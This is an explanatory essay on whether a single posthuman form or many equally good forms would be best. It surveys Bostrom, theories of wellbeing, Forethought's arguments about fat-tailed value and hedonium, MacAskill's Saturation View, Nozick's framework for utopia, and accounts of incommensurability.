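# Is There One Best Posthuman Form, or Many Equally Good Ones?

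## What the question asks

In writing on human enhancement, a posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. Enhancement means deliberately raising a being's capacities above what it had before, or above what is normal for its kind. If technology one day lets intelligent beings redesign their own minds and bodies, they will have many designs to choose from. Some philosophers think that one design, or a very narrow range of them, would be better than all the rest. Others think that very different designs could be equally good, so the choice among them may be a matter of preference. The dispute involves theories of wellbeing, the foundations of ethics, and predictions about how competition would shape a society of redesigned minds.

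### Posthumans and their forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, counts a being as posthuman if it has at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive, in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as appreciating music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed vigorous for five hundred years would qualify on healthspan alone. Bostrom admits that the three capacities overlap and that others may matter too.

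A being's form, which Bostrom calls its mode of being, consists of its capacities and the other general conditions of its life, including how it thinks and feels, how long it lives and what sort of body it has, if any. Two beings of the same form can have very different lives, one good and one miserable. So when Bostrom calls a form valuable, he means that lives of that form would tend to be good across a very wide range of plausible circumstances. He compares this to the value of money, which is normally good to have even though robbers may murder someone for it. He considers only how good a life is for the being who lives it, not what that life adds to the diversity or equality of the world.

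In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) had described the human form as a "minute subspace" of what physics permits. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and humans may be equally unable to understand posthuman concerns. In 2008 he turned this picture into an argument. Let S_H be the space of forms open to someone with current human capacities, and S_P the space open to someone with posthuman ones. S_P is enormously larger, because a longer life can take more courses and a stronger mind can think more thoughts, and there is no obvious reason why S_H should contain all the best forms. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, forests, lakes and a sea. Even before exploring them, the tribe has some reason to expect great riches there.

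The argument gives a defeasible reason to expect very good forms outside the human region, but no reason to expect any particular number of them. One form might be better than all the others, or many might be tied for best. Bostrom also doesn't claim that every form in S_P is good, since some posthuman forms would be as wretched as the worst human lives.

### Value and prediction

Whether one posthuman form is best is a question about value. It is easily confused with the question of whether redesigned beings will end up alike, which is about what will happen. Every combination of answers to the two questions is possible.

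| | Beings end up alike | Beings end up different |
|---|---|---|
| **One form is best** | All reach the best form, or all settle on the same inferior one | Most miss the best form, in different ways |
| **Many forms are equally good** | Competition or fashion leaves only one of the good forms | Beings spread out over many good forms |

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, separates the two questions with an analogy. It compares reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. Success depends partly on the island's size and distance, and partly on how well the crew can navigate. The essay concludes that the island is probably small. This is a claim about which futures are valuable, and it leaves open whether humanity will reach one.

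Uniformity would be poor evidence that beings had found the best form. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that run as software and that anyone with the hardware could copy almost at once. Economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often and replace them with minds that earn more on the same machines. A population under that pressure might well become uniform, but its common form would be whichever earned the most, whether or not it was good to live that way. Variety is equally weak evidence that many forms are equally good, since beings may differ because most of them have made mistakes.

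### Best for whom?

The claim that there is one best form has at least three readings. It can mean that one form is best for every being. It can mean that each being has one form that is best for it, which may differ from one being to another. Or it can mean that one mix of forms is best for a whole population.

The first reading differs from the second because a form can be excellent to have and still be bad for a particular being to take on. Bostrom gives an example. Suppose that Joseph Haydn had a better life than Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man, and that Bloggs agrees. It does not follow that Bloggs would gain by turning into Haydn, since he might not survive the change as the same person, or he might have a commitment to his wife that he could no longer keep.

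A little arithmetic separates the best mix from both. Take a population of ten, in which each being is either an explorer or a scholar. Suppose that an explorer's life is worth 10 units to the explorer and a scholar's life is worth 8 to the scholar, whoever they were to begin with. Suppose also that variety matters in itself, so that every pair made up of one explorer and one scholar adds 1 unit to the value of the whole. With *e* explorers, the total is

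10*e* + 8(10 − *e*) + *e*(10 − *e*) = 80 + 12*e* − *e*².

Ten explorers give 100 and ten scholars give 80. Six explorers and four scholars give 116, more than any other split (five or seven explorers give 115). Here the explorer's form is the single best form for any being, and there is a single best mix, but four of the ten beings in that mix do not have the best form. Without the bonus for variety, the best population would be ten explorers.

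A person can believe in a single ideal for the world and still expect that world to contain many kinds of being. Forethought warns that if diversity is morally important, a future of nearly identical lives, each tuned for maximum wellbeing, could lose almost all its value. It also argues that on some moral views, one arrangement of matter must yield the most value for the resources it uses, and the ideal future would repeat it as often as possible. But that arrangement might be as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or as large as a whole planet over an epoch, which would have room for many forms.

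There is also more than one possible reason why no single form would be best. Two forms may be exactly as good as each other, or they may differ so much that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Bostrom assumes only that some pairs of possible lives can be compared, and leaves open whether all can.

### What makes a life good for the one who lives it

Any judgement about the best form for a being depends on an account of wellbeing, meaning what is ultimately good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. The choice among them makes little difference in ordinary life, because money, education and health help people according to all three. Forethought points out that the theories happen to agree under present conditions, and would probably stop agreeing once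 a civilisation could design beings as it liked.

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist engineer would begin with the limits that evolution has put on enjoyment. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and boredom dulls any repeated delight. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could do without such limits, and could perhaps feel pleasures stronger than any human has felt. They argue that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters as much per second, so natural selection would have favoured making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer need not copy that imbalance. The result could be a being in permanent bliss, whether or not it had friends, knowledge or anything to do.

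Many people recoil from that being. The best-known expression of this reaction is the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted, for life, without their knowing that the experiences were unreal. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 77% of those who answered said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. A hedonist can reply that pleasure comes most reliably to people who care about other things, so distaste for the machine may be a habit worth having even on hedonist grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case.

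On a desire theory, also known as preference satisfactionism, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. An engineer could therefore make a life go well by changing the wants rather than the world. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already the case. The standard worry here is John Rawls's grass-counter, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, while others exclude unreasonable preferences. Excluding them may not rule out easily satisfied minds, because an engineer could give these minds respectable wants, such as love and achievement, and satisfy those wants in virtual reality.

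Objective-list theories hold that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desire are good for a being, commonly including knowledge, friendship and achievement. A designer with such a list would aim for a much busier being than the blissful mind, one that understands more than any human, keeps more and deeper friendships for far longer, and pursues ever more elaborate projects without losing interest. Critics call these theories elitist because they seem to imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods count only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

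These accounts have different implications for how many best forms there are. Hedonism ranks forms by one quantity, though very different minds might reach the same maximum. A desire theory easily produces ties, since the star-lover has everything it wants and a contented scholar might too. To rank one above the other, a theorist would have to show that one wants things more strongly, which is hard to do. In standard decision theory, an agent's choices fix its utility function *u* only up to a change of scale, so *u* and *au* + *b* (with *a* greater than zero) describe the same choices. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that one being's wants are stronger than another's. On an objective list theory, the number of best forms depends largely on whether one being can have every item in full and, if it cannot, on how the items weigh against each other.

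Most philosophers who write on wellbeing assume that one theory of it applies to every creature whose life can go well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this invariabilism. Its rival, variabilism, allows different theories for children and adults, or for humans and other animals. If variabilism is right, posthumans might need their own theory, and humans could not simply infer what is good for posthumans from what is good for humans.

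Even a correct theory of wellbeing would not settle which beings to create with limited resources. Suppose a mind that uses *c* units of resources has welfare *w*(*c*). Then *R* units can support *R*/*c* minds, with a total welfare of *R* × *w*(*c*)/*c*. This total is greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and with a few giant minds if it grows faster. Human-sized minds give the greatest total only if welfare grows faster than resource use up to about human size and more slowly beyond it, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence. The design that yields the most welfare per unit of resources need not be the best one to have.

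### Moral realism and antirealism

A more basic question is whether these disagreements have right answers. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or values. Antirealists deny this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists three ways to do so. Noncognitivists say that moral judgements do not aim at truth and are more like expressions of approval or disapproval. Error theorists say that moral judgements aim at truth but always fail, because the world contains no moral properties. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that minds make them, much as a diamond's price, unlike its chemical makeup, depends on what people will pay. In PhilPeople's figures, 62% of philosophers accept or lean towards realism and 26% antirealism.

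Accepting realism or antirealism does not settle whether there is one best form or many. A realist can think it objectively true that many forms are equally good, and a non-objectivist can think that a single standard applies to everyone even though minds created it. Realism is also compatible with different standards for different groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that the universe objectively assigns different duties to different castes.

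Realism does change the kind of mistake that beings could make, because if it is true, every mind in existence could agree on the best form and be wrong. Other theories tie value to the valuer. On one that Bostrom takes from the philosopher David Lewis, a person's values are exactly those things that the person would want to desire if they knew them perfectly and thought about them with complete clarity. Bostrom uses this to argue that some posthuman goods may already be values for people who cannot yet imagine them. On such a theory, one form could be best for everyone only if everyone would want the same form after this kind of idealised reflection.

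### Why it matters, and four answers

The answer matters for long-run planning because it affects how much could go wrong in a future that looks fine. Forethought defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value that humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. If many forms are equally good, then peace, wealth and the freedom to choose might be enough to bring us close to such a future. If only a narrow range of forms is nearly as good as the best, a rich and contented civilisation could miss most of the value it might have had without noticing, and an early choice of form could become practically impossible to reverse. Few people would find this obvious, but Forethought holds that if near-best futures are rare, many futures that seem wonderful to us would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction.

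There are four main positions. The one-best view is that a single form, or a very narrow range of forms, is better than all others. The many-good view is that there are many very different good forms, none of which is better than the rest. The starting-point view is that what is best for a being depends on its present nature, values or kind, so a human and an octopus with the same tools might rightly become different things. The selection view is that competition will determine which forms exist, whether or not they are good. This last view is a prediction, so a person can hold it together with any of the other three.

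## The view that one form is best

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, sets out the most developed argument for a single best form. The argument applies to what the paper calls linear views, on which twice the resources can produce twice the value. It assumes that everything a civilisation might make can be measured on one scale of value, and that each region of space adds its own share to the total. This reasoning underlies Forethought's claim that, on some moral views, the ideal future would repeat one arrangement of matter as often as possible.

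### From one scale to one arrangement

Forethought uses gambles to define its scale for the value of futures. It considers moral views that rank any two futures, even uncertain ones, as better, worse or exactly equal, and that satisfy the standard axioms of decision theory. It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at 1. A future in between has value *p* if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

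The argument also needs separability, the assumption that the value a parcel of space and time adds to the total doesn't depend on what happens in other parcels. Suppose someone must decide which of two new populations to create. It would be strange if the right answer depended on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since neither choice affects them. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson showing that, given some standard technical axioms, the only views that avoid every such dependence are those that add up all wellbeing and those that add up wellbeing above a fixed critical level.

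Suppose each copy of arrangement *i* uses *c*ᵢ units of resources and has value *v*ᵢ, and a civilisation with *R* units makes *n*ᵢ copies. The total value is Σ *n*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and the total resources used, Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, cannot exceed *R*. The value per unit of any mixture is an average of the ratios *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, weighted by each arrangement's share of the resources used, so it cannot exceed the highest ratio. The most value the civilisation can achieve is therefore *R* times that ratio. If only one arrangement has the highest ratio, the civilisation must devote all its resources to that arrangement to reach this maximum.

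For example, suppose arrangement A uses 2 units of resources and has a value of 10, while arrangement B uses 10 units and has a value of 40. With 100 units, a civilisation can make fifty As, worth 500, or ten Bs, worth 400. Splitting the resources evenly gives 450. The best future therefore contains only As, even though each B is worth four times as much as an A. So the argument favours the arrangement with the most value per unit of resources, not the one with the most value per copy.

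Linear views also make scale very important. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If the others were not put to very good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The essay accepts that larger civilisations may get more from each unit of resources through trade and specialisation, but it assumes that these gains stop at a large enough scale.

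### Why other arrangements might fall far short

It would hardly matter which arrangement is best if thousands of others were almost as good. Forethought expects very few to come close, because it thinks value per unit of resources is fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve, and a few of them can account for much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, while adult height roughly follows a bell curve.

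How many arrangements come close to the best one depends on how the scores are distributed. If a civilisation scores a billion randomly chosen arrangements and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, the best will be about six standard deviations above the mean, and more than a million arrangements will score at least half as much. If the scores instead follow a power law, so that each doubling of the score cuts the number of arrangements that reach it to a quarter, then on average only four will score at least half as much as the best, including the best one. That average stays at about four even if the civilisation tries a trillion arrangements.

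Forethought's first evidence for fat tails is that wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the popularity of creative works all have them, and so, apparently, does the good that different health programmes do per dollar. These cases are suggestive at best, since most of them concern things that are useful or popular rather than good in themselves. For things that are good in themselves, the essay quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating. But all humans, including these two, have very similar brains, and other kinds of mind might reach much higher peaks.

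The essay takes its numbers from a pilot survey in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023). They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 97 of 110 responses after removing likely bots. Respondents recalled their two most intense pleasures, rated each on a slider from 0 to 10, and wrote down how many times more intense the first was than the second. They then did the same for pain. The median ratio was two for both pleasure and pain. If each step down from the most intense experience halved the intensity, seven steps would span more than a hundredfold range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who had each drawn 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail. The lognormal simulations matched the survey answers better in all three cases.

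The survey only weakly supports a claim about all possible minds. Respondents had to rate remembered experiences numerically, and some struggled. Seven gave a ratio below one for pleasure, which taken literally would make their best experience less intense than their second best. More than 85% wrote a larger ratio than their own slider scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences into the top of a scale, but exaggeration in the written answers would produce the same pattern, and the researchers admit that they cannot rule it out. Even perfect answers would show only how much human experiences vary in intensity, not how much value different designs produce per unit of energy.

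Forethought also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a survey. Someone unsure whether the tail is fat should average over both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the resulting distribution has a fat tail. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* is *e*⁻ˣ if the tail is thin and 1/*x*² if it is fat. The chance of a score above 20 is then about one in 500 million with the thin tail and one in 400 with the fat one. Someone who thinks the fat tail is only 10% likely should put the chance at about one in 4,000. This is a good reason for a planner to take extreme arrangements seriously. It doesn't make it likely that most arrangements fall far short, because the same person still thinks the tail is 90% likely to be thin.

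### Matter arranged for pleasure

Hedonism fits the linear argument best, since it judges everything by one quantity. But whether pleasure is a single quantity is open to dispute, because the pleasures of a joke and of a hot bath seem to have little in common. Moen defends the single scale in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* by treating pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one dimension along which all experiences vary, much as sounds vary in loudness.

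*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) gave the name "hedonium" to the arrangement of matter that a hedonist would consider best. It defines hedonium as "computronium", matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible, that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems turn little of the energy they use into pleasure. So if a civilisation spread through the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium, all human and animal life would add a negligible amount to a hedonist's total. The same reasoning yields a worst arrangement, "dolorium", which produces the most pain per unit of energy. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry adds that some writers use "utilitronium" to mean hedonium, while others use it for whatever a utilitarian values most, which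 might be satisfied preferences.

The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, argues that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, seem committed to converting all the matter they can reach into matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. Self-replicating probes would spread the process at close to the speed of light. Pearce accepts that the prospect appeals to almost no one, and thinks one reason is that people expect to lose themselves in it. But he notes that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lost their sense of identity during it. He asks whether anyone would want a far stronger, endless bliss to stop.

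On his website, HedWeb, Pearce describes himself as a negative utilitarian, who puts eliminating suffering first, so he does not hold the theory that has this consequence. He counts it in favour of negative utilitarianism that it would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation. He would rather create minds whose pleasure varies but always stays very high. He argues that a mind in constant, uniform pleasure could not learn or think critically, because intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news. As a compromise, he suggests turning the rest of the reachable universe into utilitronium and leaving an island for these minds. By the hedonist's own arithmetic, keeping one galaxy out of 20 billion for them would reduce total pleasure by at most one part in 20 billion.

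Hedonium also fits badly with the idea of a best form. It might have no memory, plans or friends, and perhaps no capacity except feeling. A person who asked to become hedonium might die and be replaced by matter that feels pleasure. Hedonists can consistently reply that survival matters only for the pleasure it brings, but their argument then identifies a best kind of experience rather than a best kind of being. The argument also has consequences for everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom think that some digital minds could become what Robert Nozick called utility monsters, beings who gain far more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Nozick meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require giving them everything.

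### Knowledge and achievement

Perfectionism can also supply a single standard, but the form it ranks best is very different. Hurka (1996), in *Perfectionism*, uses the term for the view that there is an objective list of goods, such as knowledge and achievement, and that the right act is the one that most promotes them. In a narrower version, these things are good because they realise human nature, particularly human rationality.

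Thomas Hurka proposes a way to measure such goods. According to PhilPeople's summaries of his chapters, it counts a person's beliefs and intentions and scores their quality partly by how far their content extends across space, time and objects. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, Hurka again tied the value of knowledge and achievement to their generality. On this view, understanding gravity, which applies to every planet and every falling apple, would count for more than knowing how many blades of grass are on a lawn. Likewise, founding a lasting institution would count for more than tidying a desk.

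Hurka was writing about human lives, but the measure isn't capped at human abilities. Applied to designed minds, it favours a being that understands a great many of the most general truths and carries out projects across star systems and ages. This is an argument about which being it is best to be, unlike the case for hedonium. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Hurka's later book *The Best Things in Life*, he describes the best things as benefits to the individual who has them.

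Perfectionism about human nature need not hold that one life is ideal for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that people differ in talent and temperament, so one may do best to concentrate on art and another on theoretical study or athletics. This reason for variety weakens once talents can be designed. If theoretical study were a higher perfection than art or athletics, an engineer could give everyone the talent for it.

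Much then depends on how the perfections combine. Suppose a mind has 10 units of capacity to divide between knowledge *K* and achievement *A*. If its perfection is *K* + *A*, every division ties at 10. If balance matters, and perfection is the square root of *K* × *A*, an even division is the single best, with a score of 5, while 8 units of one and 2 of the other score 4. The idea of perfection doesn't settle which formula is right, or how many perfections it should include. By 2014, Hurka, in *five questions about normative ethics*, had come to think that the narrow theory of human nature leaves out some goods, such as virtue.

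### Exact ties

Suppose a standard of this kind does score every form. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous range, the probability of a tie for first place is zero, because the two scores would have to match to infinitely many decimal places. But if a judge had to give each of a thousand forms a whole number of points from one to ten, many of them would almost certainly share the top mark. Forethought relies on the first kind of reasoning when it speaks of a single most efficient arrangement. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) acknowledges in a footnote that several arrangements might have exactly the same ratio of value to cost, but calls this unlikely.

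However, scores are not independent draws, because many features of a being may make no difference to how good its life is. If two blissful minds differ only in the colour of an imagined sky, their lives are equally good to a hedonist. One might use slightly less energy, which would break the tie in value per unit of resources, but a being choosing what to become has no reason to care about that. Ties also arise easily wherever there is a limit to how good a life can be, such as having every desire satisfied.

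A bigger weakness is that the argument shows only that one form scores highest, and its lead may be tiny. As a sample grows, the ratio between its highest and second-highest values usually shrinks towards one, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy observe about remembered experiences. This holds for bell curves and for any scale with a ceiling, but not for power laws. With the power law described earlier, the highest score is typically about 1.4 times the second-highest, however large the sample. So the one-best view cannot rest on the improbability of ties alone. If a thousand very different forms score 99.9% as much as the best, a being loses almost nothing by choosing whichever it prefers. Choosing by preference would be a serious mistake only if the distribution of scores had a fat tail.

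### One arrangement and many kinds of being

The repeated arrangement might be large enough to hold many forms. In the earlier example, six explorers and four scholars made the best group of ten because each pair of unlike beings added a bonus. If that bonus arises only within a settlement, and every settlement holds ten beings, then the best future consists of copies of this one settlement, each containing both forms.

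A reader commenting on MacAskill's replies to critics of *The Saturation View* makes a similar point about friendship. On some objective-list theories, relationships are part of a good life, and a relationship with one's own clone may be worth less than one with somebody different. To do best, a civilisation would then need to fill space with whole communities rather than copies of one happy individual. The reader finds a universe of copied and improved Earths much easier to accept than one of copied individuals.

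The size of the parcels therefore limits what the argument can show. If value depends only on what happens inside a single mind, the parcels can be as small as one mind, and a uniform future follows. If value depends on friendships, cultures or shared histories, each parcel must be large enough to contain them and may hold thousands of forms. At the extreme, a single parcel takes up the whole reachable universe. It cannot be repeated, so the argument gives no reason to expect uniformity anywhere.

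### Comparison, variety and the defenders' replies

The argument also assumes that any two forms can be ranked. Forethought's essay considers only moral views that rank every pair of prospects, and a footnote in MacAskill's collected edition calls this "a very substantive assumption". If some pairs are on a par, meaning comparable although neither is better and they are not exactly equal, there may be no top score. Schwitzgebel gives defenders of the view some support in a 2015 blog post on duplicating the universe. Most people think that our universe is better, or perhaps worse, than one in which life on Earth never got beyond microbes. Anyone who thinks so accepts that universes have relative values, and so, plausibly, that there is also a fact about whether a universe that runs twice is better than one that runs once. But the microbe comparison is an easy one, and it doesn't show that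 harder comparisons also have answers.

The scale may also have no top. Rubio's *In Defense of No Best World* (2019) argues against Leibniz's idea that one possible world is the best. If a better form were always possible, no form could be best. Defenders answer that a civilisation has only finite resources. If physics allows only finitely many distinguishable arrangements of those resources, at least one arrangement must have the highest score.

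The possibility of infinite value complicates the view that one form is best. MacAskill notes that a classical utilitarian who thought infinite value possible might care most about the chance of producing it. A civilisation with this aim would try the most promising method first and then less promising ones, so each further unit of resources would do less good, and the result could be a mixture of projects. MacAskill replies that such a future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual.

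The assumption that variety adds nothing across parcels has drawn the most debate, and MacAskill himself now doubts it. *The Saturation View*, a draft that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of the same size. In one, vast numbers of very different beings all lead excellent lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off individual from the first. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. Suppose three different people have lives with welfare 10, 9 and 8. The first principle is that a change makes the world better if some people gain and nobody loses, so raising all three lives to 10 is an improvement. The second is that only welfare levels matter, so three identical lives at 10 are as good as the three improved lives. The three copies are therefore better than the original trio.

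MacAskill argues against this result mainly from two intuitions. It seems to him a tremendous loss if a moment more wonderful than any in human history never happens because the world consists of endless repetitions of another moment that is very slightly better. He also thinks that someone who could live for an immense time would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating the best one, even if boredom were impossible, and he sees no reason why variety should matter within a life but not across lives.

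Several readers defended the uniform world. One commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* thinks the first intuition counts variety twice, because people imagine being bored in a uniform world when the welfare figures already include any boredom. Another reader, on Forethought's newsletter, adds that the copies could be as happy as the varied beings only if they were deceived about their whole lives, since real life among copies of oneself would be dull. This reader thinks diversity is good because it makes individual lives better. Both replies explain why people might distrust the uniform world, but they are harder to apply to MacAskill's story of the missing moment, which involves no bored or deceived inhabitants.

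Defenders have a stronger argument when they ask what individuals would lose for the sake of variety. If near-copies matter less, one more deep and happy life could be worth almost nothing because enough similar lives already exist on planets nobody will ever visit. The forum commenter who raises this objection finds that implication very hard to accept, and points out that the value of our actions would then depend on facts we probably can't discover. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that a strict ban on such changes would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from their effects on welfare. Many perfectionists would share that worry, but a hedonist can easily accept the ban.

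The preference for variety within a life doesn't settle the matter either. A person who lives a varied life has all of its experiences and may be better off for them, but nobody has all the experiences in a varied universe. MacAskill replies that, morally speaking, all beings might be living one life, though he calls this thought poetic and doesn't want to rely on it too heavily.

If variety matters across parcels, near-best futures may still be very rare. MacAskill gives the example of a future full of joyful and diverse lives that are all human or human-inspired. On his new view, this future could miss most of the available value because it would contain no alien or AI-like forms of life. A person can therefore agree with Forethought that near-best futures are rare and also hold that the best of them would contain as many forms as possible.

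## The view that many forms are equally good

The many-good view holds that a being could choose any of many very different forms without making a mistake. This is a stronger claim than wanting a varied universe, because someone who wants variety can still think that one form is better to have than any other. The classic argument for something like this view is about societies. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that no one kind of society could be ideal for everybody, because people differ too much for one kind of life to suit them all.

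### Nozick's many utopias

Nozick lists nearly forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso, Henry Ford, Gandhi and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and then adds the reader and the reader's parents. He asks whether the best society for all of them would be rural or urban, luxurious or austere, safe or dangerous, and whether it would have marriage or religion. He finds it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everyone on the list.

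The list gives this view limited support because it fits two possibilities, which Nozick himself separates. Each person may have a single best kind of life, which differs from person to person, or a wide range of very different lives may "tie as best" for each person. Both make a single ideal community unlikely, which is enough for Nozick's purposes, but only the second is the view that many forms are equally good. If Wittgenstein and Berra needed different lives because they had different temperaments, beings who could redesign their temperaments might no longer need different lives. Nozick's next argument is more useful. Not all goods can exist together, so every way of life leaves some out, and there is little reason to expect everyone to accept the same trade-offs. But this shows only that people will disagree, and some of them could be wrong.

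Nozick works out what utopia could mean for such different people by supposing that anyone can create a world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power and may leave for worlds of their own. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. A tyrant's world would soon empty, because his subjects would all prefer the same world without him. In general, no stable world can contain a group whose members would all be better off by themselves. No one would choose to be a "queen bee" among inferiors, since people gain more from living with others whose talents match their own. Nozick admits he has not proved that any world would be stable.

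Nozick's model must restrict how creators shape people's wants, and this restriction becomes important once minds can be designed. Without it, a creator could imagine slaves who want above all to serve in that very world, and who would therefore never leave. Nozick bars creators from specifying such wants and from giving people a past that the creators know will produce them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016) gives a more familiar example, a mother who drills into her child the wish to become a dancer. We could count only authentic preferences, but philosophers disagree about what makes a preference authentic. Nozick can stipulate the restriction in a thought experiment, but a society that could manufacture minds would have to make it a law and find some way to enforce it.

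Real people cannot create their companions, and moving between communities is difficult. Nozick's nearest real equivalent to the model is the framework, a society of many communities that people may found, leave, and join if the members will have them. He identifies it with a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else. A commune within it may forbid its members to own property, as long as it forces nobody to join. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) gives the example of the Amish, who live without electricity although most outsiders think electricity improves the lives of outsiders like themselves. People who want everyone to live in one way can accept the framework only if they hope to persuade others rather than force them.

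Nozick also defends the framework on the assumption that one kind of society is best. He asks the reader to imagine cavemen sitting down to design the best society for all time. Modern planners may be in much the same position, so it is safer to let people try many communities and abandon the bad ones. This is a good argument for experiment, but someone who believes in one best form could accept it too. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that variety matters in Nozick's scheme because people's preferences differ, not for its own sake. If everyone had the same preferences, a single uniform community would serve them better.

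### From communities to bodies

Nozick did not have posthumans in mind. In a footnote he says that utopia is a place for our grandchildren, who should be recognisably part of the same family as us, and jokes that an ape's description of its own utopia would not begin with "First we evolve". Transhumanists drop this restriction. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom says that people have very different ideas of what would improve them, and that some would rather stay as they are. He concludes that people should decide for themselves which enhancement technologies to use, if any. He accepts that society may sometimes have to limit choices that substantially affect others, but thinks other people's disgust is not normally reason enough to interfere. He also cites the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism as warnings against central plans for making better people.

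Bostrom's list of values includes "morphological freedom", the freedom to change one's own body. Anders Sandberg gave the idea its best-known defence in a 2001 essay. He argues that a right to life means little without the freedom to pursue happiness, and that people pursue happiness through their bodies. He concludes that people need a right to their own bodies, which should include a right to modify them. Sandberg treats this as a negative right, so others may not stop someone from growing wings, but they do not have to pay for them. The same right protects people who refuse enhancement.

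These arguments concern who should decide, and they leave open whether the forms people choose are equally good. I may think my neighbour's new body is a terrible mistake and still believe nobody has the right to prevent it. The history of eugenics is evidence that central planners choose badly, which could be true even if one form were best. The view that many forms are equally good therefore needs further support.

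### Why no form might be best

The simplest argument for this view is that several forms could be exactly equal in value, which defenders of one best form think unlikely. A second is that forms may be too different to rank. Isaiah Berlin argued, most famously in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that genuine goods such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no arrangement could contain them all in full. Joseph Raz defined a related idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, which he took to mean that they cannot be compared. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have good reasons for each but none that settles the matter, and then they simply have to choose.

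Ruth Chang thinks that Raz gave up on comparison too early. She proposes that two things can be on a par, which is a fourth way of comparing them besides better, worse and equal. Her main argument can be adapted to posthumans. A brilliant musical mind is clearly better than a very dull scholarly one, so the two are comparable. Suppose the scholar then improves in tiny steps until it too is brilliant. It is hard to believe that one tiny step could make two comparable forms incomparable, so the musician and the brilliant scholar must be comparable. If neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par. Critics can reply that reasoning by tiny steps is unreliable, since it also seems to show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

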